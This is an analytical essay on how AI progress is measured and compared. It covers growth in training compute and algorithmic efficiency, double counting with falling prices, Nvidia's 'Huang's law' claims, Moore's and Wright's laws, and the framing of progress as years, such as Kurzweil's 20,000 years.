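On Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute grows fivefold a year and the price-performance of chips grows by 49%. Dividing the first growth factor by the second suggests that spending per training run has grown about 3.4-fold a year. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods and developers can also get more compute from the same chips by keeping them busier. In orders of magnitude per year, spending contributes 0.53 and hardware 0.17, for a total of 0.70. A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, an often-quoted estimate, adds 0.48. The combined 1.18 orders of magnitude equal fifteenfold growth a year, which means doubling about every three months and growing by a factor of 580 billion over a decade.

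Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply and argued that a good model of AI progress should include both. They found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took about 44 times less compute by 2019, a gain of roughly 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI later built an interactive forecasting model that starts in 2023 and multiplies investment, operations per dollar and algorithmic gains. It compares the result with a guess at the effective compute that would be enough for AI as consequential as the industrial revolution. The model caps gains from algorithms and specialised chips, and it limits spending to a share of world output, so spending eventually grows only as fast as the world economy.

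Estimates of the total vary slightly. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, puts the growth of effective compute at roughly tenfold a year, or a million-fold in six years. At fifteenfold a year, the growth over six years would be about 11 million-fold.

### Aschenbrenner's count

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized this kind of addition as "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). According to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, raw training compute grew 3,000- to 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He credited better algorithms with another one to two orders of magnitude, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

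He then did the same calculation for the period from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. Planned computing clusters costing tens of billions of dollars, perhaps over a hundred billion, would add two to three orders of magnitude, and better algorithms would add one to three, for a total of three to six. His best guess was about five, a 100,000-fold increase. His two trend rates, half an order of magnitude a year each, give only four over four years, so his best guess requires compute growth at the top of his range.

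Aschenbrenner left a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling", out of the sum. It covers changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step or using tools. He thought these gains were about as large as the growth in compute but hard to put on the same scale. Much of his case for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, by which he meant a system able to do an AI researcher's job, therefore depends on gains he didn't include in the sum.

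He also thought the fast growth could not last. He expected growth of more than ten orders of magnitude over the 2020s, compared with 1 to 1.5 in a decade of Moore's law, but he called much of this "one-time gains" and expected "a slow slog" after the early 2030s. The size of the economy would limit spending, and the switch from general-purpose to specialised chips can happen only once. Compounding his yearly rate over an arbitrary decade therefore contradicts his forecast.

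Compute has so far grown roughly in line with Aschenbrenner's trend. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, is 12 to 60 times the range he gave for GPT-4. That is an increase of 1.1 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, compared with the 1.2 his trend implied. But the mix of factors driving progress has changed. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Part of that improvement came from reasoning models, which count as unhobbling in Aschenbrenner's sense. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would.

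His deadline has not arrived yet. METR's results of November 2026 can support either side, because the best models can finish week-long tasks but do much worse when the work requires judgement.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Growth in training compute is fairly well known, so algorithmic efficiency is the least certain factor in the product. Nobody can observe how a 2012 method would have performed with a 2026 budget, so every estimate of algorithmic progress depends on how that performance is inferred.

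The standard estimate, published by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating performance to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a network), the amount of training data and the release date. They counted any improvement that size and data could not explain as algorithmic. This method assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, an assumption that one of the researchers calls "clearly false" in the newsletter essay. A critic showed that correcting for such differences might make the rate up to nine times slower. Compute and methods also improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. With updated data, the 95% interval for the annual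 rate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) starts instead from the capability scores behind the ECI and assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, the researchers compared small and large models within three families from Meta, each trained with a single recipe, and found that k averaged 0.168. They then calculated b for the best models over time. It rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

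The estimate of yearly algorithmic gains is sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. A lower k means that compute seems to help less, so more of the progress is attributed to algorithms. The estimated gain is fourfold a year using the Llama 2 family's k of 0.20, and twentyfold using Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. Across the three families, the possible gain ranges from none to 50-fold, and the researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 is different. Following the models with the highest b, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to ninefold.

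A more direct method gives the highest numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, it selects the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median slope is 16-fold a year. A weighted mean, with weights chosen by judgement, is 57-fold, rounded to 60. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models matched a predecessor after seven and a half months with a tenth of the compute, a rate of about 40-fold a year.

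This method selects the lowest compute figure at each level, so it favours models whose compute has been underestimated. The slopes range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 starts one of the steepest lines, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, although algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. A commenter on the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that such outliers drove the result. The author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, and the weighted mean fell only to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter conceded the point but still thought the figure too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Their forecasts for the following year differed less than the argument suggests, with the commenter expecting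 a 13-fold fall in compute and the author a 20-fold one.

The table compounds each central estimate over ten years.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Stated range | Decade factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | 1.5–64x | 59,000 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 1–50x | 60 million |
| Epoch AI, newsletter best guess | 10x | 2–50x | 10 billion |
| MIRI, median slope | 16x | none given | 1.1 trillion |
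| MIRI, weighted mean | 60x | none given | 6 × 10^17 |

Between 3x and 60x a year, the decade factors differ by 20^10, or about ten-trillion-fold. That is more than the whole growth in training compute since 2010. (MIRI's own overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.)

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can match an existing model's quality with less compute. Unlike the first developer, they know the goal is attainable, and they can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it reduces the compute needed to copy a capability without letting anyone use the same compute as the best model to train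 a better one.

Calculating effective compute at the frontier requires the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier, not the catch-up rate. Multiplying MIRI's catch-up rate of 60x a year by fivefold annual growth in compute would give 300x a year, which would be wrong even if both numbers were exact. Catch-up rates are better for estimating how soon smaller developers or malicious users could train a model as capable as today's best.

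The newsletter's figure of 10x a year is its author's best guess, though he finds it hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a nearly million-fold gain in efficiency between two networks that look fairly similar. He suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data, in which case "algorithmic" would be the wrong word for it.

### Gains that depend on each other

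Multiplying trends is safe when each would have grown at the same rate regardless of the others. But improvements to AI training often overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without individual innovations of the past decade to measure how much compute each one saved. Multiplied together, the separate savings came to a factor of 21.7, but putting all the innovations into one model reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the gains from a list of published improvements can therefore overstate the total considerably, even if each gain was measured accurately.

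Multiplying the trends also assumes that growth in any factor can make up for a lack of growth in another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that this does not hold for AI research done by AI. If research were a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students would do better work than the researcher who led the first GPT models, which he finds implausible. His model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the output it gets per unit of compute, and the slower-growing of the two determines the long-run rate of progress. The total behaves like a minimum, so speeding up the faster one changes little.

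His simulation results also depend heavily on the uncertain rate of efficiency growth. He tests whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. It does in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of the runs with the fastest fifth.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The most serious problem with simply multiplying the trends is that algorithmic efficiency may depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which it began to replace in 2017. In their smallest models, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer with later refinements. For a more demanding performance target, it needed 29 times as much, and the gap kept widening as models grew.

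The researchers extended these curves to the compute budgets of 2023. At that scale, switching to the transformer would reduce the compute needed 352-fold. The 2022 discovery that developers should enlarge models and training data in equal proportion contributes a further factor of 3.7. All the innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale contribute a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period.

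Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms could therefore come from two inventions and a steadily growing budget. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM, but its advantage over a plain transformer stays constant at twofold.

This changes what happens when one factor slows. If efficiency grows as a power of compute, A = C^a, then

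E = C × A = C^(1+a)

and algorithmic progress stops when compute does. Suppose spending on training levels off (how long it can grow is a later question), so that compute grows only with the 49% yearly gain in price-performance. If algorithmic efficiency still triples every year on its own, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year and 3.2 million-fold in a decade. Now suppose instead that the tripling came entirely from fivefold growth in compute. The exponent a is then 0.68, efficiency grows by only 31% a year at the slower pace, and effective compute grows about 800-fold in the decade. Both cases fit the same past data, and their forecasts differ by a factor of 4,000.

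The truth is probably somewhere in between, and the evidence for scale dependence is weaker than the 88% suggests. The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so estimates for 2023 compute budgets rely on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, far below 352-fold. The experiments also left out changes in training data and methods developed after 2023. Scale can't easily explain progress during a year when training compute was nearly flat, and better data seems the more likely cause. Still, a forecast that holds algorithmic growth at threefold while compute growth slows needs a justification beyond the historical trend.

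### Falling prices and double counting

Many writers cite the falling price of AI as another exponential trend. The price of a fixed capability, meaning what a customer pays to have a task done to a given standard, has dropped quickly, but estimates of the rate conflict. In 2025, Epoch AI reported a median fall of 50-fold a year, with rates from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

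Much of the gap arises because Epoch AI tracked the price per token (a word or piece of a word), while the MIT group multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to finish a benchmark. Reasoning models use many tokens per answer, so their answers can be expensive even when each token is cheap. The MIT data also began in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually steep initial drop, and covered nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The lower figure is the better guide to what a piece of work costs, but it is also an average. On a test of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

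The MIT group then took the price decline apart. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of computing. The group treated the faster fall among closed models as shrinking profit margins. It then divided the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year for algorithms. As an equation,

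fall in price = hardware gain × algorithmic gain × fall in markup

The price trend already includes the other trends, multiplied together. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes the same point about the cost of training, which falls because a dollar buys more operations and because achieving a given result takes fewer of them.

Multiplying fivefold annual growth in compute by threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency gives 15-fold growth a year. Multiplying again by a tenfold annual fall in prices gives 150-fold, but this counts hardware and algorithms twice. Over a decade, the mistake inflates the result ten-billion-fold. With Epoch AI's median price decline of 50-fold a year, it would inflate the result about 100-quadrillion-fold.

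Double counting can also be harder to spot. Aschenbrenner noticed that GPT-4 cost about as much to use at launch as GPT-3 had, despite being a far larger training effort. A model's running cost depends roughly on its number of parameters, which should grow with the square root of effective compute. He therefore took the unchanged price as a sign that algorithms had supplied about half of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale. He called the calculation naive. Cheaper chips or thinner profit margins would also hold the price down. Crediting the effect of cheaper chips to algorithms and then multiplying by hardware progress counts that effect twice.

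Prices belong in a calculation of how much AI work a budget will buy. If each year a company doubles its budget and the price of a given task falls tenfold, it can buy 20 times as much of that work as the year before. The price decline already reflects improvements in hardware and algorithms, so they need no separate factors. However, part of the decline cannot continue at the same rate for ten years. For example, a seller who charges three times the cost of computing can cut the price to a third by giving up the markup, but cannot repeat that cut.

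## Comparing AI with computer chips and other technologies

Growth in AI is usually compared with Moore's law, which describes the number of components on a single chip. That number grows 32-fold over a decade, while training compute at its recent rate grows 9.8 million-fold, about 300,000 times as much. The comparison is not like for like, because a company can also raise its training compute by buying more chips, which accounts for most of the growth so far.

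A fair comparison measures the same kind of quantity over the same years and treats spending the same way for both technologies. Even for one product, the performance of a unit, its price and the total amount in use can grow at very different rates. The years matter because rates change, as the rate in Moore's law did in 1975. Epoch AI's estimate that the price-performance of AI chips grows 49% a year is a closer match for Moore's law, since higher spending does not raise price-performance. At that rate, price-performance would grow 54-fold in ten years, less than twice the 32-fold growth under Moore's law, though the estimate covers only the years since 2023.

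Total use can grow much faster. In a May 2026 conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI now needs about 1,000 times as much computation as generative AI did two years earlier. He compared this to a world that suddenly needs 1,000 times as many cars, then multiplied by another 100 to account for the growing number of users. Both factors describe growth in demand rather than in the speed of the technology.

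### Nvidia's thousand-fold decade

In a 2023 conference talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that a single GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work) had become 1,000 times faster at inference (running a trained model) over ten years. According to HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs*, Nvidia was comparing its H100 with the much older K20X. Merritt's *Heeding Huang’s Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, gives the factors behind the gain.

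| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process (28 to 5 nanometres) | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% |

The factors multiply to exactly 1,000. The split depends partly on bookkeeping, because specialised circuits need transistors and a finer manufacturing process supplies them.

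The largest gain came from storing numbers in fewer bits. The H100 does much of its AI arithmetic with 8 or 16 bits per number, where 32 used to be standard. The circuit area needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so going from 32 bits to 8 can shrink the circuit by a factor of 16. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that, across many chips, moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on specialised circuits raised performance about tenfold. This kind of gain is limited, because designers starting from 8 bits can halve the length only three more times before each number is a single bit.

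A chip uses time and energy to read each instruction, so specialised instructions that each start a large block of multiplications reduce the overhead per multiplication. Dally said that GPUs could now be "as efficient as dedicated accelerators", meaning chips built for one kind of task. If so, little overhead is left to remove, and most of the 12.5-fold gain cannot happen again.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The factor of two is available only if a model's developers have set half of its parameters to zero in a regular pattern. Dally expects more gains from sparsity, but each one requires removing more of the model without making it worse.

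Only the manufacturing process has a long record of repeated gains, and its contribution was small, a factor of 2.5 in ten years, or a doubling every seven and a half years.

If the next decade brings one more halving of number length (worth a factor of four), another factor of 2.5 from manufacturing and another factor of two from sparsity, the combined gain will be a factor of 20. Another thousand-fold decade would need a further factor of 50 from elsewhere. Dally is confident that the trend will continue and also expects gains from better memory and communication circuits. He may be right, since one-off gains can follow one another for a long time. Moore's 1975 breakdown also included a nearly exhausted factor, and growth continued at a slower rate. But such a trend depends on a steady supply of new ideas, which is harder to extrapolate than a process that engineers repeat.

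The thousand-fold figure also leaves out memory. Epoch AI found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips doubled every four years, or grew only 5.7-fold in a decade. Suppose a K20X spent 95% of its time on arithmetic and 5% on moving data. If arithmetic became 1,000 times faster and data movement 5.7 times faster, the whole job would run about 100 times faster. Shorter numbers also reduce the amount of data to move, but even if they cut it to a quarter, the job would run only about 300 times faster.

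Nor is a thousand-fold gain per chip a thousand-fold gain per dollar. Huang said on a podcast in March 2026 that the price of Nvidia's computers was rising, although the cost of producing each token was falling. (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* has the full conversation.)

### Moore's law after 1975

Smaller transistors used to bring gains of much more than a factor of 2.5. In 1974, the IBM scientist Robert Dennard and his colleagues described how transistors could use less power as they shrank. Engineers could therefore pack more of them onto a chip and run them faster without the chip getting hotter. This stopped working when transistors became so small that their voltages could not fall much further, and heat then limited their speed.

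The slowdown in chip progress is clearest in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at under 1 megahertz in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. That is roughly a 5,000-fold increase, or a doubling every two years and eight months. At that rate, clock speeds would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached only about 6.

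Transistor counts kept growing. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, 68% more than its predecessor from 22 months earlier, according to BigDATAwire's *Nvidia CEO Touts a ‘Million X’ Speedup in AI* (2022). That implies a doubling time of about 29 months. But the computer scientist John Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, notes that the time between generations of manufacturing technology is increasing. The industry's shared roadmap for these generations lasted 25 years and ended about a decade ago because continuing it had become too hard. New generations also often lack the cost savings of earlier ones, according to HotHardware.

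"Moore's law" can refer to several baselines. The number of components per chip grew about 32-fold per decade, while computing speed grew faster than that in its best years and more slowly later.

### Huang's million against Moore's hundred

In February 2023, Huang told investors that Nvidia had advanced AI processing "by a million x over the last decade", while Moore's law "in its best days" would have delivered 100x (Insider Monkey, *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*). He repeated both figures on the March 2026 podcast. A factor of 100 in ten years means doubling every 18 months, and a factor of a million means doubling every six months.

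The two sides of this comparison cover different things. In the earnings call, Huang attributed the million-fold gain to new processors, systems, interconnects, software frameworks, algorithms and AI models. If Dally's factor of 1,000 covers the chip, everything else must have contributed another factor of 1,000. Some of that is engineering, but some may come from using more chips. On the podcast, Huang described a company that adds 10,000 computers and wants its work to run a million times faster. Each computer would then do 100 times as much, which is the gain he attributes to Moore's law. His example shows how much the number of machines matters, though it was an illustration and not a breakdown of the past decade.

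His own example of the million-fold gain is also surprisingly modest. He said in the call that a job that took "a couple of months in the beginning" now takes about ten days, which is roughly six times faster. The models had probably grown, so the computers did far more work in those ten days, but a customer waiting for a result would have noticed only the sixfold speed-up.

Both figures vary by occasion. The Decoder quotes Huang as putting AI's gain near 100,000x per decade. The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years*, a newsletter account of a 2026 lecture, quotes him as saying "somewhere between 100,000x and 1,000,000x" and adding that the difference hardly matters at that size. It puts Moore's law at perhaps 10x. AI's advantage over Moore's law could therefore be anywhere from 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold. Even the difference between 100,000x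 and 1,000,000x equals 20 months of progress at a six-month doubling time.

The name "Huang's law" is used just as loosely. According to Merritt, IEEE Spectrum used it first, and a Wall Street Journal column later made it popular. That 2020 column, quoted in The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on*, took it to mean that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years", which implies a gain of more than 32-fold over a decade. For the coming ten years, Huang hoped to "double or triple performance every year", according to a press report reposted in Nenni's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Predicts ‘Hyper Moore’s Law’ Pace for AI*. That would multiply performance by between 1,000 and 59,000, well short of the factor of a million he claims for the past decade.

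| Quantity | What contributes | Doubling time | Decade factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip (Moore, 1975) | one chip | 24 months | 32 |
| Price-performance of AI chips (Epoch AI) | hardware per dollar | 21 months | 54 |
| Computing speed (Huang's version of Moore's law) | one chip | 18 months | 100 |
| AI inference on one GPU (Dally) | one chip, including shorter numbers | 12 months | 1,000 |
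| AI processing (Huang) | chips, systems, software, algorithms | 6 months | 1 million |
| Training compute (Epoch AI) | hardware and spending | 5.2 months | 9.8 million |

Headlines often omit the word "processing". PC Gamer's headline *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT* applied the earnings-call figure to AI models, though the article added "in AI processing terms at least". Huang also omitted the word at London Tech Week in 2025, when he said that "AI has advanced 1 million times", according to Tom's Hardware's *'In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times'*.

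### If cars had improved like chips

A popular comparison holds that if cars had improved as fast as computer chips, they would reach absurd speeds and cost almost nothing. A car with a top speed of 150 kilometres an hour that became 100 times faster every decade would reach 15,000 kilometres an hour after ten years and pass the speed of light after 34. At Huang's rate of a million-fold per decade, it would do so in less than twelve years.

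The analogy between cars and computer chips takes the growth rate of one physical quantity and applies it to another with different limits. A transistor in a processor only has to switch between two states, and a smaller one can do this as well as a larger one. A car has to be large enough to carry people, and it has to push air out of the way. The power needed to overcome air resistance grows with the cube of speed, so going ten times faster takes about 1,000 times the power.

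How much a technology has improved depends on the measure used. Piston engines, for example, improved exponentially in power per dollar. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports a rate of 7.12% a year, based on data from 1896 to 1971, which is about a 200-fold increase over those 75 years. If carmakers had put the whole gain into top speed, and air resistance were the only obstacle, cars would have become about six times faster.

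Aircraft show the same split. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) measures passenger aircraft by passengers multiplied by speed. This measure grew at a rate of 12.2% a year from 1926 to 1975, or about 400-fold. Airliners became perhaps six times faster in that time, so most of the gain must have come from larger cabins. Cruising speeds have barely changed since the first jet airliners of the 1950s, because air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound.

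The analogy between cars and chips shows how unusual the growth of chips has been, but it fails as a forecast or a criticism of carmakers. A car's speed is more like a processor's clock speed, which has also almost stopped rising.

### How fast other technologies improve

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared 62 technologies and found that costs fell roughly exponentially in chemicals, energy and beer production, as well as in information technology. Information technologies improved unusually fast, but their curves had the same general shape as the others. Bill Gates once said that exponential improvement is rare and that information technology had spoiled people's expectations. The paper found little support for his claim that it is rare.

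To compare such different products, researchers need a measure of what each one is for. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, use measures that reflect what buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and fit the curve

q(t) = q(0) × e^(kt)

where q is performance and k the improvement rate. The decade factor is e^(10k). Tables often print k as a percentage, which invites a mistake. A k of 36.3% for chips means growth of about 44% a year, because the growth compounds continuously. Treating it as an ordinary yearly percentage gives a decade factor of 22 instead of 38.

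Triulzi and Magee list rates for 30 technologies, including these:

| Technology | Measure | Years | k | Decade factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication | bandwidth × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 0.651 | 670 |
| Wireless communication | data per second | 1970–2009 | 0.504 | 150 |
| Processor chips | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 0.363 | 38 |
| Gene sequencing | base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 0.293 | 19 |
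| Passenger aircraft | passengers × speed | 1926–1975 | 0.122 | 3.4 |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 0.095 | 2.6 |
| Combustion engines | watts per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 0.057 | 1.8 |
| Electric motors | watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 0.031 | 1.4 |
| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 0.012 | 1.1 |

A slow exponential trend can produce a large change if it lasts long enough. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that the price of a watt of solar capacity fell 2,330-fold after inflation in the 57 years from 1956 to 2013, halving about every five years. In the same dataset, the cost of transistors fell fast enough to achieve that reduction in under 16 years. By contrast, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and nuclear electricity generally became two or three times more expensive.

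Gene sequencing shows how strongly the period can affect the rate. Triulzi and Magee's seven data points up to 2004 give a decade factor of 19. Farmer and Lafond's 13 years of data give a yearly rate of 0.84, or a 4,400-fold fall in cost per decade. Costs plunged after 2007, when laboratories adopted machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. A comparison with AI could therefore use either of two rates that differ by a factor of more than 200 over a decade. The faster rate is also very uncertain, because Farmer and Lafond's yearly changes vary so widely that one standard error either way gives decade factors of about 400 and 49,000.

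The price-performance of AI chips has a k of about 0.40, close to the 0.363 for processors and below the k for wireless communication. AI hardware is therefore improving quickly, but not at an unprecedented rate. Algorithmic efficiency is more likely to be exceptional, because a threefold gain each year gives a k of 1.10, well above every measured rate in the table. However, the low end of its stated range, 1.5-fold a year, gives a k of only 0.41.

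Few comparable measurements exist for other kinds of software, so it is hard to tell whether AI's rate of progress is unusual even among programs. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to fill such gaps using patents. They sorted nearly all US patents into 1,757 fields and estimated each field's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the citation network. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for client-server network management, and most of the fastest fields involve software. At 228.8%, performance would double every 3.6 months, the same doubling time as METR's latest time horizons.

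These rates are predicted from patents, though, and the highest are far outside the range of measured rates on which the method is based. Even within that range, errors can be large. For electronic computation, Triulzi and Magee list a measured rate of 0.33 and a patent-based estimate of 1.02. Over ten years, the measured rate gives a factor of 27, while the estimate gives a factor of about 27,000.

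### Progress with time or with production

The comparisons so far treat improvement as a function of time. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright instead proposed that costs depend on how much a manufacturer has produced, an idea now called Wright's law. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that he considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design, but others later applied the idea to whole industries. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), the cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well.

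In their general forms, the two laws are

Moore: cost = a × e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = b × x^(−w)

where t is time and x is cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. Under Wright's law, each doubling of x lowers cost by the same percentage. If cumulative production itself grows exponentially at rate g, substituting it into Wright's formula gives a steady exponential fall over time, with m = w × g. Both laws then make the same forecast. For example, if cumulative production doubles every year and cost halves every two years, w is 0.5, and each doubling of production cuts cost by 29%.

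Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of their technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) got similar results for 51 products and explained that the laws would be easier to tell apart if production had fluctuated more. Even a perfect fit to Wright's law would not prove that production causes improvement, because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

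The Second World War provides a better test, because governments suddenly ordered far more military equipment. A later study by Lafond and others, which Singh and colleagues summarise, found that growing production experience and a trend independent of production contributed about equally to falling costs.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart can also hide a steep rise in research effort. Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), calculated that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This means research effort doubled about every ten years over four decades just to keep chip density growing at a constant rate. As contrary evidence, Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Magee in which performance kept improving exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. But patents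 are an imperfect measure of effort, and comparisons with AI usually rely on the chip industry, where research effort did rise steeply.

The difference between the laws becomes important when production stops growing. In the earlier example, cumulative production doubled every year and cost halved every two years. If yearly output now stays constant, cumulative production after ten years will be six times today's level. Moore's law still predicts a 32-fold fall in cost, while Wright's law predicts a fall of only the square root of six, or about 2.4-fold. AI's growth rates come from years when spending, chip production and research effort all rose quickly, so past data alone cannot show which forecast would be closer if that growth ended.

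## Measuring progress in years

Few readers can picture a growth factor of a million, and the ECI has no growth factor at all, because its zero point is arbitrary. Writers who want to convey the pace of AI therefore often express it in time. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, for example, mentions economic models in which automated research squeezes "many years of progress at the current rate" into months. Such claims rest on a division:

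years of progress = gain in the period / yearly gain at the reference rate

The reference rate is a past rate of progress used to measure later progress. If an index used to rise 15 points a year and then rises 30 points in twelve months, that gain equals two years of progress at the reference rate.

Progress in a quantity that grows exponentially can be measured in doublings, so its new pace relative to the old one is the old doubling time divided by the new. In METR's January 2026 table, time horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. At the longer trend's rate, each year of progress since 2024 would have taken about 2.2 years.

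The reference rate has to stay fixed. Recalculating it every year makes an acceleration appear to fade even if nothing slows down. After one year at the old pace and one at twice that pace, the average is 1.5 times the old pace, so a third year at the doubled pace counts as only 1.33 years of progress.

### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Suppose an index x rises at rate r₁ in the reference period and at rate r₂ later, so that the later pace is r₂/r₁ times the reference pace. A linear change of scale, y = a + bx, multiplies both rates by b and leaves this ratio unchanged. Epoch AI chose 130 and 150 as the fixed points of the ECI, but any other pair would give the same number of years. Years are therefore a safer unit than percentages for an index of this kind.

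A curved change of scale does not cancel. If y = f(x), the rate of y at any moment is the rate of x multiplied by the slope of f at the current score, and the new pace becomes

(r₂ / r₁) × f′(x₂) / f′(x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are typical scores in the two periods. Later models have higher scores, so a curve that steepens makes progress look faster and a curve that flattens makes it look slower.

For example, suppose an index rises 10 points in each of two years, and the time horizon doubles with every 5 points. If the horizon starts at one hour, it reaches 4 hours after the first year and 16 after the second. The pace is constant when measured on the index. It is equally correct to measure progress in hours, in which case the first year adds 3 and the second adds 12, so the second year brought four years of progress at the first year's rate.

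The acceleration disappears on some choices of scale. For example, if we scored each record-setting model by its release date, progress would always be exactly one year per year. Nobody would use that scale, but it shows that the trend alone can't settle whether progress has sped up. The choice of scale also needs a justification. The ECI's is that, in its statistical model, a given rise in score multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever the starting score. This is a sensible convention, but equal rises aren't necessarily equally useful or equally hard to achieve.

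### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil produced the most famous figure in this unit. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he predicted that the 21st century would bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the time. His premise was that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The century's first decade would then run at twice the pace of 2000, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times. Ten years at each pace make

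10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

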